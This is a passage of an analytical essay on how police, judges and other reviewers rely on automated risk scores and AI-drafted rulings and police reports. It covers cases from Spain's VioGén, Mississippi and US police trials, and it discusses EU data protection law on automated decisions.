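*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, attributes the 95% figure to "a 2014 study". *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an external audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, names Zurita Bayona as the study's author. San Martín Segura's references list it as a psychology doctoral thesis from the Autonomous University of Madrid, with data on the use of the forms up to December 2013.

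*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the ministry's handbook on the forms by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Jorge Zurita Bayona among its collaborators. That makes the number more credible, since he was close to the system and had little reason to make the police look passive.

It also means there is less evidence than there seems to be. Eticas wrote that its own data showed the 95% figure, but it cited the thesis as the source. The figure then became one of the main results in Eticas's online summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, where a reader could easily take it for a new measurement.

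In a 2024 New York Times investigation, which The Star republished, Spanish officials said that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time. Officers' habits may have hardly changed in a decade, or the officials may have been repeating a familiar number. A version of the form introduced in 2019 added a separate calculation of the risk of a lethal attack, which could raise the level automatically. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases had almost doubled with the new version. If the formula now catches more of the cases that officers used to raise by hand, they should have less reason to override it, so even an unchanged 95% could mean something different today.

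### A power to disagree in one direction

San Martín Segura found that officers could raise a woman's risk level under the 2019 rules but never lower it, and the 2025 rules also allow only increases. The restriction is understandable because it prevents an officer who finds her unconvincing, or has known her husband for years, from lowering it.

But the rule makes a high agreement rate almost inevitable. If officers think the score is too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 15%, they can raise the low scores but have to leave the high ones alone. The records then show 95% agreement, although the officers disagreed with the software in 20% of cases. Officers could often think a score is too high, because the first form is designed to err on the side of caution. If the same restriction applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data, his figure does not show how often they did.

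Officers also influence the score before they see it, because they decide whether a man's behaviour counts as extreme jealousy, or whether a frightened woman's silence means "no" or "unknown". An officer who senses danger might mark the doubtful indicators as present and then have no need to override the score. Another might leave the level at "low" but arrange extra patrols, and the 95% would include both cases.

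Because protection depends on the score, Eticas concluded from the agreement rate that the algorithm is in effect making the decision. But the rate can't show whether officers examined the case before accepting the result. The designers would also see some agreement as a success. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén, told The New York Times that investigations used to depend on "the experience of the policeman", and that the tool could help a young officer who meets a victim late at night. San Martín Segura described this as one of the purposes of such tools, which restrict police discretion and make decisions easier to audit.

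I expect an inexperienced officer to do better with the form than without it, but that officer might not recognise the exceptional case in which the form leaves something out.

### Women killed after a low score

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén, according to government figures from 2024. The ministry would not release their scores. The New York Times instead examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency that included the scores of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk.

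The scores do seem to carry some information, even though 56% of the women killed were in the groups rated as facing little risk. Those groups made up about 83% of all active cases in 2024. Women with higher scores made up the other 17% of cases but 44% of the deaths, so their chance of being killed was nearly four times as high, even though they were supposed to receive more protection. This ratio is only approximate because the killings and the active cases come from different years.

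A low VioGén risk rating is much less certain than the word "low" suggests. The ministry's figures show that 14% of women rated at low risk, and 8% of those rated at negligible risk, reported being harmed again. A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team, described by AlgorithmWatch, measured VioGén's accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with further violence has a higher score than one without. The results ranged from 0.658 to 0.8, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

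The ministry objected that the scores of women who were killed don't give an accurate picture of the system. Some died more than a year after the first assessment, and some were killed by a different partner. It also pointed out that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. The first two objections are fair. The fall in repeat attacks is encouraging, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it came from the software.

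In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and neighbours heard her screams. An officer at a station near Madrid clicked through VioGén's questions, and the system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

The neighbours told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them. Staff at her children's school had also seen signs of trouble, but nobody had asked them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview. With better information, the officer could have answered the questions differently or raised the score afterwards, so the failure began before the score was calculated.

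The score's influence may also have continued long after the interview. Hemid obtained a restraining order within days, but her family said her husband ignored it. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, he was told the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". If that is accurate, people were still treating the score as decisive after the facts had changed.

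### When the score reaches a judge

The police send the result to the prosecutor and the court, where a judge should provide an independent check and can order protection whatever the score. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She appeared in court the next day with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against the state.

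A judge in Castellón faced a similar decision in 2018. A woman had recorded her husband threatening that they would all end up dead, and she asked the court to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, the father killed both girls. According to the mother's lawyer, the police forms did not yet consider the risk to children, so the score was a poor guide to whether the girls would be safe with him.

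Both judges gave other reasons, and nobody can know what they would have decided without the score. The two cases became news because they ended terribly, so they can't show how often judges defer to the score. But they show that a second decision-maker can receive a police score as a reason in its own right, without the doubts of the officer who filled in the form.

The ministry had foreseen part of this problem. San Martín Segura notes that the ministry designed the forms for the police, not for judges, and advised caution about using the first score in court because the form tends to overstate risk. In Seville and Castellón, the danger was that the score would understate risk.

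A judge who doubts the score can ask for a forensic assessment. Since 2020, however, forensic staff have been advised to use a software form adapted from the police form. They may choose another method, but if they use this form, both assessments could overlook the same thing and appear to confirm each other.

### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024 and updated its procedures to match in the summer of 2025, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The most visible change was the removal of the "negligible" risk level, so every woman in the system is now rated at low risk or above. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explained that the old label had seemed to conflict with reality when serious attacks followed.

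Calling these cases "low" instead of "negligible" matters for how officers and judges read a score, since "low" at least indicates some risk. But Eticas had found that 45% of cases were at the old bottom level, and renaming that level doesn't in itself add police protection. The change also complicates comparisons over time. More of the women killed in future will have had a "low" score simply because that level now includes cases that VioGén would once have called negligible.

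The new rules state that an officer supervises and adopts the final assessment, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. In practice, officers can still only raise the risk level. They must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. Only 35% of the women whom Eticas interviewed had known their score. Telling women the reasons may be a useful check on both the officer and the software. For example, a woman who hears that she is at low risk because her partner has no weapon can point out that he bought one last month.

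The caseload has grown by about two-thirds in six years. AlgorithmWatch reported about 61,000 active cases in January 2020, and by February 2026 there were 102,567, according to IAEST's *Violencia de género. Febrero 2026* (2026), a bulletin from Aragon's statistics office. Official counts for victims under 18, in Sistema VioGén's *Sistema de Seguimiento Integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026), give an idea of how cases are distributed across the new risk levels. Of 1,312 active cases at the end of May 2026, 1,026 were low risk, 256 medium, 30 high and none extreme.

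Partners or former partners killed 26 women in Spain in the first half of 2026, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Junio 2026* (2026). The regional government of Madrid has called for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk. That proportion is roughly what one would expect if most women in the system have that rating, so it is weak evidence that the new version is worse, but it is a good reason to examine those three files. The Ministerio del Interior's committee that analyses each killing could usefully publish whether the officer had considered raising the score.

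### Is lack of time the reason?

Spanish police have complained of overload. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day and that his force could not protect every victim. A national police union said some officers were each responsible for more than 100 women. A representative of rural officers said police outside the big cities often had to choose between these cases and other crimes.

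Specialists are also scarce. AlgorithmWatch counted 654 officers in the Civil Guard's specialist teams for women and children in 2017, fewer than one per station. The 2004 law behind VioGén envisaged teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors. The government created several, then cut them back during the austerity after the 2008 financial crisis.

None of this shows that busy officers accept more scores than officers with time to spare. The ministry could find out by comparing override rates in quiet and busy weeks, if it keeps both the automatic score and the final one.

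Lack of time could affect decisions in at least two ways. A hurried officer may accept a score that a calmer one would question. The same officer may also ask fewer questions and not interview the neighbours, which makes the score itself worse. The Hemid case fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. More time to review the score would not have supplied the missing interviews.

Raising a score also creates work. An officer who moves a woman from low to medium commits colleagues to patrols and to a new assessment every month. Under the 2025 rules, an officer whose unit lacks the staff must tell whoever can assign more and record the problem in the system. Even an officer who has plenty of time and no faith in the software may still find it easier to leave the level alone if they know that nobody is available.

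Eticas went further and wrote that the system gives only as many extreme scores as its resources allow. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rules, under which the thresholds don't change while the system is running. The designers may have considered resources when they set the thresholds, but the foundation's summary doesn't show that they did. The summary also gives two different figures for the share of women who received protection, one in seven and 3%.

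Some failures had little to do with haste. The police interviewed Escarraman for about five hours before VioGén rated her risk as negligible. Another woman, Luz, said she repeatedly received low scores because she was afraid and ashamed to tell the whole story to officers, some of whom she knew. Her risk level rose to extreme after she found a specialist lawyer. A different interviewer might have helped her more than extra time.

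### The Basque tool

Basque police have used their own questionnaire, the EPV-R, in some form since 2007. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes it as 20 questions worth up to 48 points. A total above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high and above 24 severe. Officers must ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of those that best predict violence.

Several answers depend heavily on the officer's judgment. One question awards up to three points for jealousy, and another adds a point if either partner comes from a non-Western culture. The police apparently have no list of countries for this, so the officer decides which cultures count. Two officers could therefore score the same couple differently and both report that they had followed the tool.

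As with VioGén, officers may raise the result but not lower it. Oskar Fernandez, the chief inspector who developed the police platform, said "we normally increase" it. This would be the opposite of the Spanish figure, but the force doesn't record how often officers do so. Fernandez also said that no woman under the force's protection had been murdered since 2011. Twenty women were killed in the region between 2011 and 2020, and the public statistics don't show which of them had police protection.

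There is some reason to want officers to raise the tool's risk scores often, since accepting every score would leave its underestimates uncorrected. A preliminary 2022 study of cases already classed as severe found that, with a cut-off of 10 points, the tool rated 53% of them as low risk.

The judge receives the EPV-R score in every case. Julián García, who spent 14 years as an examining judge in the region and contributed to the study, recalled getting little explanation of how the police had reached the score. He thought it unreliable in cases without weapons or visible injuries. In one case, a man watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her doorbell at night, until she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. The EPV-R score was low, but García considered the risk high and granted a protection order.

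García was working under time pressure, since judges on duty sometimes have to decide within an hour. His experience contrasts with the Seville and Castellón cases and shows that a hurried judge can disregard a score when the facts are clear and the judge knows what the tool tends to miss. He thought unclear cases were harder, and those are the cases where judges are most tempted to rely on a score.

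### No score at all

Norwegian police officers often didn't carry out the risk assessment at all. They use SARA:SV, in which the assessor considers a list of risk factors and then forms a professional judgement, without using a formula. Figures from 2018 showed that six police districts had used it in fewer than 40% of partner violence cases, and one in only 24%. GREVIO, the expert group that monitors the European convention on violence against women, also found that officers lacked the skills to use it properly.

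Norway responded by giving the task to specialist analysts from December 2022. This may have improved the assessments, but it made them depend on a few people. In Oslo, the share of cases with an assessment reportedly fell from almost 100% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 because analyst posts were vacant.

The fall in Oslo is better evidence about staffing than anything available from VioGén, because the city and the method stayed the same while the number of analysts changed. It also suggests that when overloaded staff have no ready-made judgement to accept, they leave the case without one.

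This may be worse for a victim than a score that an officer accepts too readily. A woman in Spain should at least leave the station with a risk level and some compulsory protection. Replacing VioGén with expert judgement, as some critics want, would require enough experts on duty every night, even when some are ill or have quit.

### From a match to an arrest

Unlike a risk score, which concerns someone already in a case, a facial recognition match can bring in someone the police had no other reason to suspect. A detective who picks one of the faces the software returns has already rejected the others, so an override rate means little for these matches. The important question is whether the detective finds other evidence before making an arrest.

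In January 2025, The Washington Post examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of these departments had policies requiring officers to corroborate a match. The newspaper also identified at least eight people whom police had wrongly arrested, and concluded that basic checks, such as asking about an alibi, would probably have cleared most of them.

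These findings show that de facto automation happens in some investigations, in the sense that the match determined who would be arrested. We can't infer from them how common it is, because the reporters could examine only departments with usable records, and a detective who looks at a match and discards it may leave no record.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, one of the best-known cases, helps to separate the possible causes. Someone stole watches from a shop in October 2018, and software matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the recording but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, and officers arrested him at home in January 2020.

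The police arrested Williams fifteen months after the theft, so they were not acting in an emergency. The second identification was weak corroboration because it came from the same poor image and a selection of faces that the software had influenced. A detective could have spent a whole day on this procedure and still learned very little about whether Williams was in the shop.

Understaffing may still have contributed. A detective with too many cases might skip the alibi because visiting an employer takes an afternoon. If that were the main cause, we would expect the same detective to be equally careless with an anonymous tip, whereas a detective who trusted the software too much would check the tip but not the match, even in a quiet week. The Washington Post found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", which suggests misplaced trust. No facial recognition result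 justifies that description, and an officer who believes it will see no reason to check an alibi.

More detectives would help a unit that lacks time to follow up its leads, but would help much less if the unit thinks the software has already solved the case.

### Fines from a roadside camera

Cameras that catch drivers using their phones produce far more images than people could examine. In Queensland, Australia, software screens the photographs for possible phone and seat belt offences, and people review the ones it flags before the authorities issue a fine.

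Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras take a million photographs and the software passes 10,000 to human reviewers. Checking those at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, compared with almost 2,800 for the full million. If 7,000 of the flagged photographs show a real offence, a careful reviewer will reject the other 3,000, an override rate of 30%, while a reviewer who approves everything will fine 3,000 innocent drivers.

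The 990,000 discarded photographs are an example of open automation, which most drivers would be happy with. Some offenders escape, but no penalty is issued until a human reviewer has had the chance to reject it.

Someone reviewing a photograph of a driver has a real chance of noticing a mistake even in a few seconds, because the evidence is in the image. A wallet in the driver's hand may look like a phone, but the reviewer can zoom in or reject a doubtful image. A police officer checking a VioGén score has no comparable evidence of what the alleged abuser will do next, and has to look for it elsewhere.

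## What changes when software drafts the ruling or the police report?

To find out whether a draft ruling describes the evidence correctly, a judge has to read the case file, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save. The draft gives an answer and the reasons for it, but the evidence is still in the file. Someone reviewing a roadside photograph, by contrast, has the evidence and the software's answer on the same screen.

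Suppose a judge spends 50 minutes reading the papers for a motion (a request for a ruling) and 40 minutes writing the decision, and that a good draft cuts the writing to ten minutes of editing. A judge who still reads everything saves 30 minutes per motion and can finish eight in an eight-hour day instead of about five, while one who edits the drafts without opening the files can finish 48. The numbers are invented, but whenever reading is a large part of the job, much of the time that could be saved comes from skipping it.

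Omissions are also harder to find in a draft than citation errors. A reader can look up a case that the draft cites, but if the draft leaves out a witness who supported the losing side, it will read just as smoothly, and only someone who knows the file will notice.

Judges have long signed rulings drafted by their law clerks, the lawyers who assist them. But a clerk has normally read the file and can answer the judge's questions about it. If the clerk has passed the work to software, the judge may be relying on a draft written without anyone having read the file.

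### How many judges draft with AI?

Few US federal judges report using AI to write rulings. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the main federal courts below the Supreme Court, and 112 replied in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two judges, or 1.8%, used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

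The response rate was 22.3%, so these figures are uncertain. The researchers' margin of error of about nine percentage points doesn't account for differences between the judges who replied and those who didn't. About 25 of the 112 used AI weekly or daily. If the other 390 judges were half as likely to do so, the share for the whole sample would be about 14%, and if none of them did, it would be 5%. The survey could also understate use, since judges who use AI may have preferred not to discuss it.

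Fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work had said in an earlier answer that they used specific AI tools, three of them weekly. They may have forgotten occasional use for research, or not thought of an AI feature in a familiar legal database as AI.

Judges may know even less about what their staff do. Only 20.4% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and 24.1% had no official policy. Some said they didn't know whether their staff used it. One judge worried that when editing an employee's work, they might miss nuances they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and thought AI multiplied this risk.

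Another judge, who had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, was unlikely to notice invented precedents in a lawyer's brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. This is one judge's account and concerns lawyers' writing, but the same judge would have just as little time to check a ruling drafted by software.

### An AI clerk for busy courts

Most American judges work in state courts, which the survey left out. Some of these courts are trying software from the start-up Learned Hand that writes research memos and draft orders. The company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Washington Post). When it announced the Michigan contract, Learned Hand (2025) said it wanted to help judges get decisions right "even under increasing caseloads and time pressure".

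The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing the software in February 2026, under a contract worth about $314,000. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarize motions and help with tentative rulings, which a judge can still change. A court spokesperson said that staff were testing it on motions the court had already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. In Riverside County, seven attorneys have access to the tool, but the court does not use it to draft tentative rulings.

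Emails from Riverside show how workload can influence what a court wants to automate. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, asked for a list of the motions and tasks "that generate the most pain". A court executive named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over lawyers' fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested "things with the largest paper records", such as petitions from people sentenced to death. These were ideas for later; the current trial of the software is in civil and probate cases. A summary saves the most time on the largest files, but checking it also takes the longest, so a busy reviewer would have the strongest reason to skip the check on those files.

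Learned Hand has tried to make checking quicker. Its software compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), and judges can look at those sources. This should catch most invented cases and make false statements easier to find. It helps much less with omissions, because a draft can have a good source for every sentence and still ignore the defendant's best argument.

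Learned Hand told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which older legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently have nothing to disclose. The people in the case couldn't tell from the signed ruling whether the judge had spent an hour on it or a minute.

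One Los Angeles judge feared that judges would use a draft "as a reference point and then get stuck to that initial analysis", the same anchoring problem that affected the pathologists who saw an AI's estimate. Judges can reduce anchoring by deciding before they see a draft. Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles, Christopher Patterson in Florida and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey of judges, all told Wu that they decide first and then use AI to write up the result.

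If judges decide the case before the software drafts the ruling, the software doesn't decide who wins. But writing a ruling can be a way of testing the decision. A judge who can't find a convincing answer to the losing side's argument may realise that the decision is wrong. Software given the result may produce a fluent justification anyway, and the judge may never notice that the argument was hard to answer.

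### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His temporary restraining order, an emergency ruling that lasts until a court can hear more argument, named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint. It cited declarations by four people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case. These counts come from PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a conservative opinion column about the later appeal ruling. The order also misquoted the law and blamed it for ending college programmes that apparently never existed.

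Two days later, the state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order. He replaced it the next day, removed the original from the public record and dated the new version 20 July. The replacement still cited a 1974 appeal case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not seem to exist. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, had pointed this out by the end of the month in *"Federal Judge’s Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). In August, Wingate nevertheless issued a longer-lasting order, called a preliminary injunction, that incorporated the replacement by reference.

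In October, Senator Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate about the errors. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a general-purpose AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case. He said that drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check, but that this early draft had reached the public record without that review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" but did not say whether he had read the draft before it was released.

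Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all the cited cases to the final draft. These measures should catch another invented case, but they are less likely to catch a misleading summary of the evidence unless the second clerk also reads the file.

In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, asked the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over. It cited the use of AI in particular, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. On 22 October, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court set aside the injunction and ordered the district court to assign the case to a different judge. The ruling also allowed the blocked parts of the law to take effect once the time for seeking a rehearing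 ends, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

Legal 500's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) reprints the court's reasons for the reassignment. Judge Jerry Smith thought Wingate would have substantial difficulty setting aside his earlier views, partly because Wingate had cut the invented facts from the order without explaining why it should stand without them. Smith also reasoned that sending the case back to Wingate would lower public respect for the courts, and that the benefits of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeating work. The court also found serious legal errors, so AI was not the only reason Wingate was removed from the case.

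Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical", meaning that they did not affect his core legal reasoning or the result. If so, he chose the result himself and the software supplied part of the justification. This differs from an officer accepting a risk score unread, because the software would not have determined who won. But the parties and the appeals court can test a decision only through its reasons, and some of the reasons in this one referred to people who did not exist.

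The case is good evidence that an unchecked AI draft can become a court order, but there is little sign that workload caused the failure. Wingate mentioned "a very busy docket" at the end of his letter without offering it as an explanation. The appeal court blamed carelessness and an apparent policy agenda in the passages of its ruling reprinted by Legal 500 and in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Haste could still have contributed, because emergency orders are urgent even in a quiet court.

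At least two other judges have issued orders with similar errors. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, attributed his to an intern's use of AI and said the draft had skipped the usual review. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that don't exist.

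In Mississippi and New Jersey, lawyers in the cases alerted the judges to the errors. In a default judgment, there is usually nobody on the other side to do that, and a plausible but incomplete summary is much harder to spot than a fictitious case. We therefore can't infer from the known failures how often judges sign drafts that nobody has checked.

### From a recording to a police report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that it can influence decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea offers. If an officer approves a false statement in a draft, a prosecutor and a judge may later rely on it without watching the recording.

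Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. According to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the software turns the camera's sound into a transcript, and the officer enters details such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. A language model (GPT-4 at the time) then writes an account of the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion.

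According to Axon, the officer must fill in missing information, review and edit the text, acknowledge that AI helped write it and confirm under oath that it is accurate. Departments can also set a minimum amount the officer must contribute. The software can insert deliberate errors for the officer to correct, much as airports test baggage screeners with false images. Finding one shows that the officer paid some attention to the text, but the officer may still overlook something the draft left out.

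Omissions are likely because Draft One works from audio. If an officer saw a knife on a table but didn't mention it, the knife will not be in the transcript. Officers in the study by Adams and colleagues therefore learned to describe aloud what they were seeing and doing while the camera was on.

An officer is better placed than a judge to notice what is missing, because the officer was there. But reading a fluent account may change what the officer remembers. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, considers this problem impossible to solve even in theory. Officers could reduce the risk by writing down what they remember before reading the draft, but that would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

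Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided in September 2024 not to accept police reports drafted with AI. In an email quoted by the technology site TechBriefly, they told police chiefs that the tool would probably lead many officers to approve "narratives with unintentional errors in them". This was a prediction, and the prosecutors did not have a count of how often officers approved such errors.

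If police departments kept the software's first drafts, an auditor could count errors by comparing each draft with the signed report and both with the recording. Without the draft, nobody can easily tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer. Adams and colleagues note that Ferguson has asked whether the defence should receive the instructions given to the software and the logs of its use.

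### Does a police draft save time?

An officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, said in Axon's publicity that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search. The software produced a draft in eight seconds, but that figure doesn't include the time an officer needs to check the draft.

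Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. The table gives their estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Number | Average without AI (minutes) | Estimated change with AI (minutes) | 95% range (minutes) |
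|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All except the longest 5% | 717 | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 | 0 | −3 to +4 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The estimate for all reports is too imprecise to be much use, because a few recorded times were extremely long and probably included breaks or other work. Among reports under four hours, the data are consistent with a saving of about six minutes at most, whereas an 82% cut would save 42 minutes. Leaving out long reports could distort the comparison if the software affected which reports ran long, but the researchers also found no significant effect in a year of data covering 6,084 reports.

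The narrative alone might still take 82% less time to write, but officers also have to enter details of every witness and piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common incidents. The trial took place in one department in 2024. Newer models may write better drafts, but officers won't read them any faster.

Later experience has been similar. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing its drafts took up some of the time it saved, according to the digital rights group EFF. Manchester had also stopped using it in 2024, according to the blog Techdirt. In England, Hertfordshire police tried a different tool that turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that these statements were harder to read than those written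 by officers and that some contained invented details. The ACLU quotes Adams as saying that this tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

These results don't show that officers approved drafts without reading them. Officers who did that should have finished much sooner, so the lack of a time saving in Manchester is consistent with real checking, although it could also mean that data entry took up most of officers' time.

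### Can a supervisor catch what the officer missed?

After an officer signs a report, a supervisor usually reviews it. In a later experiment, Adams and others asked 92 experienced supervisors to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, but the supervisors did not know which. They approved only about 22% of the reports in each group.

However, their guesses about which reports involved AI were no better than chance. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, and tended to rate them as less complete. They still approved the AI reports as often as the others.

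The lower accuracy rating could be partly due to chance, because there were only 20 AI reports and the researchers tested several qualities. All six ratings favoured the reports written without AI, but they aren't independent of each other because the same people gave them all. The supervisors were also judging how accurate a report seemed. The ACLU was reassured that supervisors could recognise weaker reports. Adams and his co-authors were more worried that the supervisors' standards for approval didn't reflect those weaknesses, which seems more important if a prosecutor is going to rely on the approved report.

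Axon published its own comparison of 59 reports drafted with its software and 59 written by officers alone. According to Adams and colleagues, the software-drafted reports had better terminology and coherence, and were similarly complete and objective. A report can use the right terms and still describe the incident wrongly, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

### What happens to the time saved?

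Supporters of drafting tools argue that judges and officers should spend less time on routine writing and more on questions that need their judgement. Rodriguez told Wu that a clerk would take between 30 minutes and an hour to compile a timeline that AI produces instantly. Patterson said that starting from a draft is always faster than starting from scratch, and courts where judges have no clerks may benefit most. If a judge uses the time saved to read a disputed contract, the parties may get a better decision.

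The argument is strongest for repetitive work. In mass proceedings, such as those for which Germany's StruKI project prepares costs orders, many cases raise the same questions. Once a judge has settled them, there may be little left to check except names, dates and amounts. A timeline is also easy to check if each entry links to a page in the file, although the judge still has to consider whether an important event is missing.

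For disputed rulings, however, the evidence that AI saves time comes mainly from statements by judges and vendors. Adams cites a study of doctors that suggests smaller gains. Those who used AI to write up their notes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and did just as much work after hours. Courts could run a similar test by randomly choosing which motions come with an AI draft, then measuring how long judges spend on the file and how many errors reach the signed ruling.

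Even if the software saves time, that time may not go to the difficult cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* suggests that faster police reports could make policing cheaper and give officers more time for other work. A department that uses the whole saving to cut spending will have fewer officers, each as busy as before. Axon's chief executive told investors that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. If the software then saves as little time as it did in Manchester, the remaining officers will each have more reports to write and less time to check each draft.

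A court could make the same mistake with software that does save time. With drafts, the judge in the earlier example could read every file and finish eight rulings a day. If the court set a target of twelve, the judge would have 40 minutes for each ruling. Editing would take ten of those, leaving 30 minutes for a file that takes 50 minutes to read.

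## When does the law treat a signed decision as automated?

Judges who are given 30 minutes to read a file that takes 50 will still sign rulings. If their signatures count as real human involvement, the people affected can't use data protection law's safeguards against automated decisions and have to rely on ordinary rights such as an appeal.

### Civil claims and criminal cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data in the European Union. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: automation is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract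 and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Police and prosecutors follow a different law when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680 (the Law Enforcement Directive) requires every member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A suspect's consent is not enough, which is sensible because few people in a police station are free to refuse. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

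A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation. According to *Netherlands Data Protection & Privacy* (2025), a legal guide, the Dutch parliament implemented this one through the Police Data Act and the Judicial Data and Criminal Records Act. A Dutch suspect would therefore normally rely on those acts, and a Spanish suspect on Spanish law.

The GDPR covers a court that uses software to process debt claims, while the national rules that implement the Directive generally cover criminal courts. Under both regimes, data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. This protects judges from government interference, but it also prevents the regulator with the most expertise in automated decisions from inspecting how a judge used a draft ruling.

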